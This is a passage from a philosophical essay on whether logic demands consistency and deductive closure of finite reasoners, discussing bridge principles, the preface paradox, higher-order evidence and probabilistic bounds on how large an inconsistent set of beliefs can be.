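In a 2004 manuscript that he never published, John MacFarlane replied that the simple rule is only one of many ways to connect logic with belief. A *bridge principle*, in his terminology, is any principle of the form "If A and B entail C, then …", where the blank contains a claim about what someone ought, may or has reason to believe. Three choices generate the principles on his list:

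- **Strength.** The principle can say that a person *ought* to have a certain attitude, that she *may* have it, or only that she *has a reason* to have it.
- **Attitude.** It can concern believing C, or merely not disbelieving C.
- **Scope.** The "ought" can cover only the conclusion (if you believe A and B, you ought to believe C). It can cover premises and conclusion separately (if you ought to believe A and B, you ought to believe C). Or it can cover the whole combination (you ought to make sure that, if you believe A and B, you believe C).

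This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles. Restricting each to entailments the person knows about gives another 18, for a total of 36.

Two of them show how much these choices matter. According to the *demanding* principle, if A and B entail C, anyone who believes A and B ought to believe C. According to the *lenient* principle, if A and B entail C, a person ought not to believe A and B while disbelieving C. Outside the museum, the demanding principle requires Ines to believe that the building is closed, whatever she sees. The lenient principle allows her to give up either premise, and it never requires anyone to form a belief about socks and pigs. But the author of the preface still violates the lenient principle, because she believes each of her statements and disbelieves their conjunction. So did any mathematician who accepted the usual axioms and thought Fermat's Last Theorem false before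 anyone had proved it.

Restricting the lenient principle to known entailments would excuse the mathematician. MacFarlane objected that the less logic people knew, the freer they would be to believe whatever they liked. He thought this was backwards, because people study logic to learn how they ought to revise their beliefs, including how they ought to have revised them while they were still ignorant.

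The preface writer's case needs a different amendment, which replaces "ought" with "has a reason" so that her evidence of past mistakes can outweigh her logical reason not to disbelieve the conjunction. Some philosophers reply that she has no such logical reason at all. MacFarlane kept the stronger "ought" and accepted that the requirements of logic and modesty conflict, so that she falls short whatever she does. On his view, both requirements still apply to her even though she can't meet both.

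Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency is a separate requirement. If someone believes both p and not-p, her evidence can't support both beliefs, so she already has a belief she shouldn't have. According to Kolodny, this is her only mistake, and beliefs that fit the evidence will be consistent without any further rule. His explanation works well for contradictory pairs but much less well for the preface paradox, where the evidence seems to support every statement in the book and also the belief that at least one of them is false. Anyone who thinks the author has still done something wrong needs a requirement of consistency in addition to the requirement to follow the evidence.

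### An ideal that nobody can reach

One can keep a very strict standard of rationality by denying that people who fall short of it deserve blame. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that calling someone with paranoid delusions irrational doesn't imply that they could do better. No car can be perfectly efficient, but a more efficient car is still better, other things being equal. There is also no reason to set the standard at what human brains can manage, since humans may not be the best possible thinkers. On this view, a more capable finite reasoner falls under the same standard as people do and comes closer to meeting it.

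Christensen's reason for making logical omniscience the end point of this scale comes from an earlier example. Cherry and Kelly are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and Kelly also believes that she is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry has made no mistake, but Kelly has made a serious one. Christensen argued that a reasoner who never made mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, similarly argues that our ordinary judgements about who is rational support a requirement of logical omniscience. He holds that the logical facts themselves give everyone justification for believing them.

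Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, answers that Kelly's mistake is special because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. He adopts Harman's proposal that a person must believe a consequence of what she knows only if she is or ought to be interested in it, and only if it is simple or she recognizes it. She may believe or ignore other consequences. So even if everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, that justification permits them to believe it but does not require them to.

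Dogramaci also thinks the word "ideal" misleads people. A philosopher can ignore the limits of memory and speed, as a physicist ignores friction. But an ideally *rational* person is someone who breaks no rule of rationality, and she would need unlimited speed only if some rule demanded it. He says rationality no more requires people to calculate faster than it requires them to count the beans in every jellybean jar. A slow reasoner could therefore be perfectly rational, and speed alone would not make a reasoner more rational.

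This account still has to explain what it requires of a reasoner who is interested in a hard question. Every consequence in first-order logic follows by some series of simple steps. Someone who badly wants to know whether a theorem is true might seem to have an interest in each step on the way to it, in which case the account would require her to take them all. Dogramaci could reply that she doesn't know which steps lead there, so she has no particular interest in them. A more capable reasoner would foresee more of the steps, so the account would require more of it.

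Christensen compares rationality with chess, where even Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal play and nobody concludes that the ideal is a mistake. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a believer can leave a question alone. This is a good reply to the demand for deductive closure, since a person who fails to believe some consequence of her beliefs has often just not considered the question. It does not help against the demand for consistency, because a mathematician who believes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false has already taken a position. One can therefore accept Dogramaci's case against omniscience and still think that an ideal reasoner's beliefs would be consistent.

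### Doubting a correct proof

A different argument against the ideal of omniscience depends on what a reasoner knows about its own reliability. Skipper's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* describes Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who has written down a flawless proof of a logical truth. She then learns that someone secretly gave her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning while she worked. In Christensen's version, the drug causes mistakes in 99 per cent of people, who don't notice anything wrong with their thinking, and the other 1 per cent are immune. Suppose that Dr. Smart is immune but has no way of knowing it.

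1. Call the theorem T, and let M be the claim that a mistake in reasoning has led her to believe T although it is false.
2. After hearing about the drug, she should give M some credence, say 0.3. It would be dogmatic to assume that she is one of the lucky few.
3. If M is true, T is false. So her credence that T is false should be at least 0.3, and her credence in T should be at most 0.7.
4. But T is a logical truth, so probabilistic coherence requires credence 1 in it.
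5. So she would be less rational if she met this requirement.

Skipper argues that this conclusion holds even if Dr. Smart never makes logical mistakes. How reliably her mind works is a question of fact like any other, and she has strong evidence that it has just been working badly. If an infallible logician should sometimes doubt a logical truth, then logical omniscience is not an ideal of rationality.

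As Skipper reports, Smithies replies that an ideal Dr. Smart would doubt her proof but remain certain of T, because she is perfectly sensitive to logical truths. Skipper objects that she would then have to think, "I most likely made a mistake in my proof, but I nevertheless ended up with a true conclusion. Lucky me!" If this happened to her many times, she would have to believe in an incredible run of luck. Schwarz suggests a better defence. An ideal agent wouldn't base its belief in logical truths on reasoning at all, so evidence of bad reasoning would be irrelevant to those beliefs. Skipper could respond by imagining a drug that disturbs whatever the agent relies on instead. Schwarz's defence is not available to a finite reasoner, however capable, because it has to work proofs out and can therefore get evidence that it did so badly.

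Christensen concludes that ideals of rationality can conflict. A person should respect logic, follow her evidence and keep her beliefs in line with her views about what she ought to believe, but Dr. Smart can't do all three. Skipper thinks this conclusion violates a version of "ought implies can" that is hard to give up. We can call a baseball fan irrational even if he is psychologically unable to stop wishful thinking about his team, because he would meet the standard if his mind worked better. But no improvement to Dr. Smart's mind would let her meet all three demands, because doing so is logically impossible.

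Christensen can reply that each demand can be met on its own. They add up to an impossible duty only if someone who ought to buy coffee and ought to buy cake ought to buy both. This is agglomeration again, applied to duties instead of beliefs. The principle is very plausible in the shopping example, but the preface paradox shows that a step from each to all can fail for beliefs, so it is at least worth questioning here.

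The drug example also weakens the comparison with efficient cars, as Christensen admits. If he ignored a warning about the drug and became certain of his theorem, he would come closer to probabilistic coherence but be less rational. Similarly, if the preface writer forgot her past mistakes and dropped the preface belief, her beliefs might become consistent, but only because she had lost good evidence. So one can't measure how rational a finite reasoner is by how close it comes to the ideal.

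Skipper's argument is about certainty and does not justify inconsistency. Dr. Smart might respond to a milder warning by lowering her credence in T from 1 to 0.98, and she could still believe T. A more capable reasoner with an excellent record should usually doubt its proofs less than people doubt theirs, but it should still doubt them somewhat.

### Commitments that outlast inability

Someone who borrows money and then loses her job still owes the money, though her inability to pay may excuse her for paying late. Some philosophers similarly think of the demands of logic as *commitments*, which a reasoner is answerable for because of what it believes, whether or not it has noticed them. According to Skovgaard-Olsen, Isaac Levi regards consistency and deductive closure as ideals that people are obliged to approach by improving their abilities through education and aids such as computers, handbooks,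 and pencil and paper. A person can fall short and still accept the obligation, as long as she recognizes that she needs to improve.

Robert Brandom developed a more public version in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, someone who asserts a claim becomes obliged to defend it, and allows other people to rely on it and refer challenges back to her. Her *acknowledged* commitments are those she is disposed to avow, and her *consequential* commitments are whatever follows from them. If she says that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, she is also committed to the claim that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, even if this has never occurred to her.

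A speaker with inconsistent commitments is like someone who has promised to be in two places at once. She can't keep both promises, but nobody would conclude that she has promised to be everywhere. Likewise, a listener who notices a contradiction should stop relying on the claims involved, but has no reason to treat the speaker as if she had asserted every claim.

Skovgaard-Olsen turns this into a pair of bridge principles, one for speakers and one for critics. Suppose A and B entail C. A speaker who has asserted A and B must accept a challenge based on C, then either stand by C or withdraw A or B. A critic may hold the speaker to C but has no duty to search for it. This deals with several of Harman's objections, because the speaker can drop a premise, nobody is likely to challenge her on trivial consequences such as the one about socks and pigs, and neither party has to work through infinitely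 many consequences.

When Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in Frege's axioms, for example, Frege saw at once how serious the problem was. Wolfgang Spohn, in a passage quoted by Skovgaard-Olsen, comments that Frege had not been irrational to believe the axioms and would have been irrational only if he had stuck to them after reading the letter. If Frege had been answerable only for contradictions he could see, nothing would have been wrong with his position until the letter came. It is more natural to say that his system was already at fault, but that he had an excuse until he read the letter.

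Skovgaard-Olsen argues that a speaker's responsibility to accept challenges does not expire, in response to the worry that she would face too little criticism if nobody around her were good at logic. The speaker remains open to criticism as people learn more about what follows from her claims, so she has a motive to look for problems in them before others do.

He also suggests that psychologists should test whether people accept logical challenges in an argument, rather than whether they reason perfectly alone. The Wason selection task, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, provides some encouraging evidence. About 10 per cent succeed alone, compared with about 70 per cent when they discuss the problem in groups. Transcripts from a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil show that some groups worked out the answer together instead of copying it from a member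 who already had it. This is only one small puzzle, but it raises a problem for tying duties to ability, because a group may be able to draw an inference that none of its members could draw alone.

A more capable finite reasoner that asserted Frege's axioms would have the same commitments as Frege but a much weaker excuse, because the derivation of the contradiction is short and the reasoner could probably find it unaided. It could also hold people to consequences of their claims that no human critic would have noticed.

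### The author as her own critic

Skovgaard-Olsen also uses the distinction between speakers and critics to give a new reading of the preface paradox. In the chapters of her book, an author makes claims about her subject and commits herself to defending them. When she writes in the preface that the book contains errors, she is acting as a critic, advising readers how far to rely on those claims.

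This second role causes her difficulty because a critic judges a book by comparing it with her own beliefs. Someone else's book will usually differ from them somewhere, so she can easily say that its author has made mistakes. But when she judges her own book, she is comparing her beliefs with themselves and every statement passes, so she can acknowledge her fallibility only by contradicting herself.

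Skovgaard-Olsen recommends that readers keep two lists of an author's commitments. The first contains the claims in her chapters and may well be consistent. The second contains her commitments as a critic of her own work and is bound to be inconsistent. Readers can set the second list aside and keep relying on the chapters, while remembering that some of the claims may be wrong. The author remains rational because her two obligations are both sensible, even though they conflict.

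But the paradox seems to return for the readers. Suppose a reader checks every statement in the chapters, finds each one well supported and believes it. He also knows how many mistakes readers found in the author's earlier books, so he believes this one contains a mistake. His beliefs are as inconsistent as the author's, even though he is not defending the book or advising anyone about it. Skovgaard-Olsen says readers should give more weight to the author's fallibility than to her confidence and should judge each claim for themselves, and this reader has done both. The two lists help to explain which assertions other people can use, but they don't determine what he should believe.

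Greater ability would not remove the author's difficulty either. A more capable reasoner could check its chapters more thoroughly before publishing, but however well it weighed evidence, it would eventually have to rely on what seemed to it to be good evidence. When it reviewed its own book, it would still be checking its beliefs against those same beliefs.

### Duties that grow with ability

Cherniak wanted the requirement itself to fit finite reasoners. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his condition of *minimal consistency* requires only that if inconsistencies arise among a reasoner's beliefs, it will sometimes eliminate some of them. Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like this are too weak to describe a reasoner at all. For example, someone who repaired a few contradictions only on Tuesdays would satisfy minimal consistency.

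Cherniak strengthened his account with a theory of *feasible inference*. Psychologists can rank inferences by how easily and reliably a given kind of creature makes them, and can find out which of its stored beliefs it can recall in a particular situation. The easier the inference and the more accessible the beliefs, the more we can demand of the creature. The theory fits his view that people owe more consistency among the beliefs they have in mind than among those in their memory, and it implies that creatures with different minds have different duties.

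Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, objects that Cherniak puts no limit on how different they could be. A creature might do advanced logic with ease and yet be unable to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and windy". Evnine argues that no rational creature could be like this. His argument about "and" runs as follows:

1. A rational creature can grasp theories, in the modest sense of having a view about some part of its world. People could do this in the Stone Age.
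2. A theory is a set of claims, and to grasp it is to take those claims together as one thing.
3. When the things to be taken together are claims, the natural way to do it is to join them with "and".
4. The creature must recognize that each claim is necessary to that particular theory, so it can infer each claim from the whole. It must also recognize that the claims together are enough, so it can infer the whole from them.
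5. So it can infer A from "A and B", and it can infer "A and B" from A and B.

Evnine answers a possible objection, that people had theories for thousands of years before anyone invented set theory. He replies that they needed only the everyday idea of several things taken together, which set theory later made precise. He does not defend his starting point, and says only that grasping theories is a plausible condition for being rational.

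Evnine's argument uses the inference from A and B to "A and B", which also underlies agglomeration, but it doesn't require the preface writer to believe the conjunction of all her statements, because grasping a theory is different from believing it. A historian of science can grasp the theory that heat is a fluid without believing it. The argument also doesn't show how many claims a creature must be able to join together, so at most it sets a minimum. No rational creature could plead that it was unable to make the simplest inferences with "and", but beyond that minimum Cherniak's duties could still vary with ability. Evnine allows that some creatures might be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, and if duties track feasible inference, those creatures would owe far more than we do.

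Suppose two reasoners have the same beliefs, including a contradiction that involves 40 scattered statements. One is a person who could not find it in a lifetime, and the other is a more capable reasoner that could find it in a minute. If duties depend on ability, only the more capable reasoner has a duty to remove the contradiction. And if someone enhanced the person's memory and speed overnight, she would wake up with a new duty, although her beliefs and evidence had not changed. This seems less strange when compared with learning to swim, which may also give someone a new duty to rescue people from drowning.

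If beliefs determine commitments, both authors have been answerable for the contradiction all along, and becoming more capable only removes the person's excuse. Once a reader points out the contradiction, both views require both authors to respond, provided the person can follow the explanation. The views disagree mainly about conflicts that nobody has found.

MacFarlane's point about ignorance counts in favour of commitments, because if duties depended entirely on ability, a reasoner could limit its duties by remaining weak. Cherniak's defenders could add a duty to improve one's abilities, but it is hard to see why a reasoner should want to get better at finding contradictions unless the hidden ones already mattered.

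### When checking costs too much

A reasoner that can check its beliefs may still have good reason not to. Skovgaard-Olsen says a critic has to weigh the effort of further checking against the risk of accepting an error. Suppose a full check of a book would take ten hours and had a 20 per cent chance of finding a mistake that would otherwise waste 20 hours of readers' time. The check would save four hours on average, less than the ten it would take. A reasoner that worked a hundred times faster could do it in six minutes, which would make it worthwhile.

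But a faster reasoner can also do other things faster. If it could use those six minutes to write an appendix that saved its readers 30 hours, it should write the appendix first. The more a reasoner can do, the more it gives up by checking its beliefs, so even a very capable one might reasonably leave many of them unchecked.

Deciding when to stop takes effort too. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people should *satisfice*, which means choosing the first option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them to find the best. Someone looking for a flat, for example, could take the first one that meets her standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that working out what counts as good enough may be as hard as finding the best option. An author could likewise waste a week calculating how long to spend on checking.

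"Ought implies can" excuses only inability, so it does not excuse a reasoner that could check its beliefs but has better things to do. If the duty was to take reasonable care, the reasoner may have fulfilled it even though it stopped early. But it remains committed to what it has asserted, and it cannot justifiably ignore a contradiction that somebody else finds, even if it had good reasons not to look for one.

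The author of the preface already knows that her beliefs are inconsistent, so the effort of checking them does not excuse her. Her excuse is that repairing the inconsistency would require her to give up true beliefs or good evidence. A more capable reasoner misled by the same documents would have to give up as much.

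## Probability arguments: how many beliefs must be consistent together

Suppose an author has a credence of 0.99 in each of her book's 500 claims, and the claims are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so she should be more than 99 per cent confident that the book contains an error. Her reason for the preface belief is that she has made many slightly doubtful claims, and she would still have that reason if she could keep all 500 in mind at once.

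More careful research might let her avoid the preface belief. If her credence in each claim were 0.9999, the chance that all 500 are true would be about 95 per cent. But if she then wrote a work of 50,000 claims to the same standard, the chance would fall to about 0.7 per cent. In general, if n independent claims each have a small chance ε of being false, the chance that all are true is about e^(−nε), where nε is the expected number of errors. At least one error is more likely than not once the expected number passes about 0.7, and 99 per cent likely once it passes 4.6. A more capable finite reasoner therefore avoids the preface belief only if its error rate per claim falls faster than the number of claims in its books grows.

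The claims in a real book are rarely independent. Suppose all 500 claims come from a single archive, which has a 1 per cent chance of being forged. If it is forged, every claim is false; otherwise, every claim is true. The author should still have a credence of 0.99 in each claim, but she should also have 0.99 in the conjunction of all 500, and only 0.01 in the preface belief that at least one is false. An author therefore has to know how her errors would be correlated to know how confident to be in the whole book.

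The chance that at least one claim in a book is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each is false, however the claims are connected. If there are 500 claims and each has a 0.9999 chance of being true, that sum is 0.05. So an author can't coherently have a credence of 0.9999 in every claim and also be 99 per cent confident that at least one of them is false. If her past books make her practically certain of an error, her average credence in the 500 claims should be at most 0.998. Her record is therefore a reason to be slightly less confident of her claims.

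### A bound on inconsistent groups

An author who had only credences would find nothing paradoxical here. Credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.993 in the preface belief obey the laws of probability. The paradox returns on the threshold view, because with a threshold of 0.95 she believes all 500 claims and the preface belief too. But the threshold view still rules out some inconsistencies:

1. Suppose n beliefs are jointly inconsistent. Then at least one of them is false in every possible situation.
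2. So the probability that at least one is false is 1.
3. That probability is at most the sum of the chances that each is false. So those chances add up to at least 1.
4. Their average is therefore at least 1/n, and at least one of the n beliefs has a chance of 1/n or more of being false.
5. So if every credence exceeds 1 − 1/n, no n of the beliefs are jointly inconsistent.

This bound is tight because in a fair lottery with n tickets and one guaranteed winner, the credence that any given ticket will lose is exactly 1 − 1/n, yet the tickets cannot all lose.

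The table shows what the bound guarantees at several thresholds. The last column gives the smallest number of independent claims in a book whose author could believe each claim and also believe that at least one is false.

| Credence needed for belief | Largest group that must be consistent | Shortest book with a preface paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5/6 | 6 | 10 claims |
| Above 0.95 | 20 | 59 claims |
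| Above 0.99 | 100 | 459 claims |
| Above 0.9999 | 10,000 | About 92,000 claims |
| Above 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | About 13.8 million claims |

Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives 100 rather than 459 as the minimum number of claims needed for the paradox at a threshold of 0.99. His number is lower because he allows the claims to depend on one another. The paradox needs the fewest claims when they resemble claims about lottery tickets, where one error makes other errors less likely.

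A person who can hold six beliefs in mind at once can use a fairly low threshold for belief. If she believes only claims in which her credence is above 5/6, the beliefs she has in mind at any moment are bound to be consistent, so she doesn't need to test them. A reasoner that holds a million beliefs in mind has the same guarantee only if its credence in each is above 0.999999. Very few beliefs about history meet that standard, because clerks misdate more than one treaty in a million.

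This reasoner could lower its threshold and hope that its beliefs are consistent. But if it has a credence of 0.9999 in each of a million independent claims, it should expect about 100 of them to be false and be almost certain that at least one is. It would then see the entire inconsistent set. So it must either believe much less than a person with the same evidence or tolerate inconsistencies it can see.

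In 1999, James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens used variants of both paradoxes to infer, from what someone believes, the credences that would make sense of those beliefs. Suppose Ines believes that her ticket will lose in a lottery of 100 tickets but not in one of 50. Her threshold for belief is then between 0.98 and 0.99, and any 50 of her beliefs should be consistent. Someone who has never thought about her credences can therefore use her judgements about lotteries to work out how much consistency she owes.

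### Why the number of conflicting beliefs matters

Kyburg's defenders treat an inconsistency among four claims as serious but tolerate one spread over thousands. The probability bound offers an explanation of this difference that does not depend on how many claims a person can think about at once. If four claims cannot all be true, at least one deserves a credence of 0.75 or less, whereas 501 claims that cannot all be true may each still deserve a credence of 0.998.

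Kevin Knight proposed a measure in 2002 that makes this comparison precise. His degree of consistency for a set of sentences is the highest number η such that some assignment of probabilities gives every sentence a probability of at least η. A consistent set has degree 1, because one can give all the probability to a situation in which every sentence is true. A set containing an outright contradiction has degree 0, and the pair p and not-p has degree ½. If n sentences are inconsistent but any n − 1 of them are consistent, the degree is 1 − 1/n:

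- The birdwatcher's two identifications and her belief that at least one is wrong have degree 2/3.
- The claims in a 500-claim book, together with the preface belief, have degree 500/501, or about 0.998.
- The beliefs that each of 1,000 runners finished ahead of the next, and the last ahead of the first, have degree 0.999.

A reasoner with coherent credences can believe every member of a set only if the set's degree of consistency is above the reasoner's threshold for belief. The set's size alone does not determine that degree. If two of the 500 claims contradict each other, the degree drops to ½, even if the other 498 add no inconsistency.

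Probability also helps with the most serious objection to Kyburg, that the denial of any belief in an inconsistent set follows from the others. When a conclusion follows from several premises, the chance that it is false is at most the sum of the chances that the premises are false. Suppose a person has credences of 0.99 in three claims that together contradict a fourth. Their chances of being false add up to 0.03, so she should be at least 97 per cent confident that the fourth is false. The writer of the 500-claim book can also validly argue against her first claim from the other 499 and the preface belief. But the chances that those premises are false add up to about 5, so the argument guarantees nothing about its conclusion. She can accept every premise and still dismiss this argument, but that does not entitle her to dismiss the argument against the fourth claim.

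Makinson similarly came to treat agglomeration as a "lossy" rule, one that may lose some probability each time a reasoner uses it. Two claims at 0.99 guarantee a probability of only 0.98 for their conjunction, three guarantee only 0.97, and by 100 claims the guaranteed minimum is zero. An argument from a few such premises is still reasonable. With premises at 0.9999, a reasoner can combine 100 of them and still have a credence of at least 0.99 in the conclusion, so more probable premises allow longer arguments.

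### When no consistent set does better

Foley argued that if it were always irrational to knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs, people would have to believe only what is certain or avoid forming any opinion about how accurate their beliefs are. Later philosophers made his argument more exact by counting true and false beliefs.

Suppose a trusted quizmaster tells Anita that exactly one of her 100 answers is wrong. Each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and she must judge every answer true or false. If she judges them all true, she is certain to make exactly one mistake. To be consistent with what the quizmaster said, she would have to judge exactly one answer false. She would then have a 1 per cent chance of making no mistakes and a 99 per cent chance of making two. That averages 1.98 mistakes, nearly twice as many as if she judged every answer true.

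In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson presents joint work with Easwaran that turns this way of counting into a general requirement. In each possible situation, the perfect set of judgements affirms every truth and denies every falsehood, and a reasoner's distance from it is the number of mistakes in the reasoner's judgements. Consistency requires that this number be zero in at least one possible situation. Easwaran and Fitelson require only that no alternative set of judgements would make as few mistakes or fewer in every situation, and fewer in some.

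In 2015 they proved that a set of judgements fails this test if and only if it contains a group in which at least half the judgements are mistaken in every situation, and more than half in some. Anita's judgements contain no such group, because only one of them is ever mistaken. Fitelson argues in *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)* that anyone who satisfies a suitable requirement to follow the evidence also passes the test. Following the evidence doesn't guarantee consistency, since the two conflict in the lottery and preface cases.

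These reasoners must take a side on every question, but Easwaran's imagined reasoner, Dr. Truthlove, may also suspend judgement. She gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and gets nothing for claims she doesn't believe. Easwaran assumes that W is at least as large as R, because otherwise Dr. Truthlove would gain by believing both sides of every question. If her credence in a claim is c, believing it has an expected score of Rc − W(1 − c). This is positive when c is above W/(R + W), which is therefore her threshold for belief. Someone who minds an error nine times as much as she values a truth should believe whatever is more than 90 per cent likely.

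Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and Dr. Truthlove believes of each that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win. Three of her four beliefs are true and one is false, whichever horse wins. If each true belief adds R to her score and each false belief subtracts W, she scores 3R − W. If she believed only that one of them will win, she would score R. Her inconsistent beliefs therefore score higher as long as W is less than 2R.

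The bound also follows from the scores alone, without using credences. A group of n jointly inconsistent beliefs contains at least one falsehood, so it scores at most (n − 1)R − W. If W is greater than (n − 1)R, the reasoner would do better in every situation by dropping the whole group. This happens exactly when the threshold W/(R + W) is above 1 − 1/n.

Easwaran replaces consistency with *strong coherence*, the condition that no other set of beliefs scores at least as well in every situation and better in some. When W is greater than R, strong coherence forbids believing both p and not-p. It also requires believing whatever follows from any single belief, but not what follows only from two or more beliefs together. Dr. Truthlove's beliefs are strongly coherent if some assignment of probabilities gives every possible situation a probability above zero and she believes exactly the claims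 it puts above the threshold. Easwaran had hoped to prove the converse, but he found strongly coherent sets of beliefs that no assignment of probabilities matches, the smallest of which involve four situations.

The accuracy argument against consistency is weaker than it may appear. If we score the writer of the 500-claim book with R = 1 and W = 9, counting only her 500 claims and the preface belief, each claim adds 0.9 to her expected score and the preface belief adds about 0.93, for a total of about 450.9. Dropping the preface belief or any one claim would make her beliefs consistent and leave her expected score at about 450. She loses much more if she must also believe the conjunction of everything she believes and have a credence above 0.9 in it, because she can then keep only about ten claims. So accuracy gives her a strong reason to reject agglomeration but only a slight one to reject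 consistency. Her better reason for staying inconsistent is that she would otherwise have to drop a claim at random or ignore her record.

Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same threshold as Easwaran. But Easwaran treats beliefs as real and credences as a convenient summary of them, whereas Dorst treats credences as real and a belief as a credence that is high enough for the purpose at hand. He thinks the threshold varies with the question. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people have one each. Dorst would say he thinks Steve will win if asked who will win, but he would say he thinks Steve will lose if asked whether Steve will win or lose. Dorst's theory never permits him to believe both at once, but it permits many inconsistencies among larger sets of beliefs.

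He also says that so many philosophers expect beliefs to be consistent and deductively closed because they are describing certainty. Certainty does have these properties, since the conjunction of any number of claims with probability 1 also has probability 1. If he is right, the preface writer owes full consistency only among the claims she is certain of, and a history book may contain no such claims.

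In *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, Littlejohn (2024) says that a theory of rational belief must allow the right kinds of inconsistency. Easwaran's theory does this well if the disvalue of a false belief (W) is large enough relative to the value of a true one (R). When W = 9R, it forbids inconsistency among nine or fewer beliefs but allows it among the many beliefs stated in a long book. It does less well when W is only slightly greater than R, because it then allows someone to believe of each horse in a three-horse race that it will lose.

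### Keeping beliefs consistent

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher also asked what a person should believe if she values truth, but they required her beliefs to be deductively closed from the start. Dorst objects that this requirement doesn't follow from the value of truth, and says that Levi and Maher would have reached the threshold view without it. They could reply that people need beliefs as premises, and that a belief is not much use if people can't safely combine it with others.

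Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, strengthen this reply by showing that rejecting agglomeration is not enough. The paradox also arises from *modus ponens*, the rule that lets a person infer q from p and "if p, then q":

1. In standard logic, "s₁, s₂ and s₃ are not all true" is equivalent to "if s₁, then if s₂, then s₃ is false".
2. An author who believes this and s₁ may infer "if s₂, then s₃ is false".
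3. She also believes s₂, so she may infer that s₃ is false.
4. But she believes s₃.

The same steps work for a book of any length, so an author who gives up agglomeration but keeps modus ponens still ends up believing a claim and its denial. Wheeler (2005), commenting on Hawthorne and Bovens in *On the structure of rational acceptance*, had already said that a satisfactory solution needs a logic for claims that people accept without being certain of them. Treating modus ponens, like agglomeration, as a step that can lose probability would provide rules, but a reasoner would have to track how much probability it had lost.

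Lissia and Sprenger prefer to restrict both rules, by analogy with conflicting duties. For example, Laura, a perfectionist historian, has a reliable therapist who asks her to put one deliberate mistake into her new book. Her best choice is to follow this advice, but for each particular claim, her best choice is to report it correctly. They think logicians should limit the rules for combining such duties rather than abandon them, and should treat beliefs the same way. On their account, high credence is enough for rational belief but not necessary for it.

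Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep consistency, deductive closure and a version of the threshold view. In his theory, a person believes exactly what follows from her strongest belief, so her beliefs are closed, and they are consistent as long as that belief could be true. The strongest belief must also be *stable*, meaning that her credence in it would stay above ½ if she learned anything compatible with it. If she distinguishes finitely many possibilities, each with nonzero probability, then each possibility her belief leaves open must be more probable than all the excluded ones put together. The threshold for belief depends on her credences and on which possibilities she distinguishes, rather than being fixed in advance.

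On the preface paradox, Leitgeb suggested in 2014 that an author who publishes a book commits herself to the truth of the great majority of its claims, not all of them. For the book of 500 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the chance of at most ten errors is about 99 per cent. If the author distinguishes only between at most ten errors and more than ten, her belief that there are at most ten is stable, and it is compatible with the preface belief that the book contains at least one error.

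But an author who distinguishes every possible combination of true and false claims can believe almost nothing. Her strongest stable belief is that the 500 claims are not all false. Any stronger belief would rule out possibilities that together are more probable than one it leaves open. If someone asks her about a single claim, she can distinguish just two possibilities and believe the claim. She could say "yes" to each of 500 separate questions and still say that the book contains an error. Leitgeb's theory would keep her beliefs consistent only within each question. This restriction suits people, who take up one question at a time. A more capable reasoner that considered all 500 claims together, in full detail, would lose nearly all of these beliefs.

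Smith's view that a person's justified beliefs must be consistent has a different basis. Dorst counts him among the philosophers who think that one should believe a claim only if its falsehood would be abnormal, not merely improbable. If an error in any given claim would be abnormal, so would an error anywhere in the book, and the author should not believe that there is one. This keeps her beliefs consistent, but errors in long books seem normal, and every book she has written has needed corrections.

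In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén proposes that consistency and closure apply to what a person takes as given while trying to understand something, not to her beliefs. A historian explaining the causes of a war can take all her claims about it as given and draw conclusions from them freely, setting aside her belief that some of them are false. This explains why she should fix a contradiction in her account, and it lets her admit elsewhere that the account contains mistakes.

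### Reasoners whose credences are incoherent

The bound is seriously limited for finite reasoners because it assumes probabilistic coherence, which requires credence 1 in every logical truth and therefore logical omniscience. A person with incoherent credences can have credence 0.99 in each of three claims that cannot all be true. Lewis may well have been this confident about the directions of Nassau Street and the railway, and about the two being parallel. A threshold of 0.99 would then not have ruled out an inconsistency among his three beliefs, although it would rule out any inconsistency among 100 beliefs of a coherent reasoner.

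So a finite reasoner with high credences still has to check whether its beliefs conflict. When it finds a conflict, it can use the bound to work out whether its credences must change. If its doubts about the conflicting claims add up to less than 1, its credences were incoherent and at least one has to change. If the doubts add up to 1 or more, as they do for the writer of the 500-claim book, the conflict gives no reason to change any of the credences.

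Easwaran's argument from scores does not assume that people have credences, which he considers an advantage in describing people who are not logically omniscient. Such a person simply has a set of beliefs that may not be strongly coherent. The possible situations in his argument are those the person has not ruled out, so they may include some that could never occur, such as Hesperus not being Phosphorus, although both names refer to Venus. But she still needs to know in which of these situations each of her beliefs is true. A mathematician who doesn't see that n of her beliefs conflict can't see that she would score better without them. Dorst suggests describing imperfect reasoners by several sets of coherent credences, as theorists of fragmentation do. The bound would then apply within each set but not to beliefs drawn from different sets.

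Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed in 2017 that a finite reasoner can benefit from becoming more coherent even if it can never be fully coherent. For suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy, moving towards coherence in the right direction makes the reasoner more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

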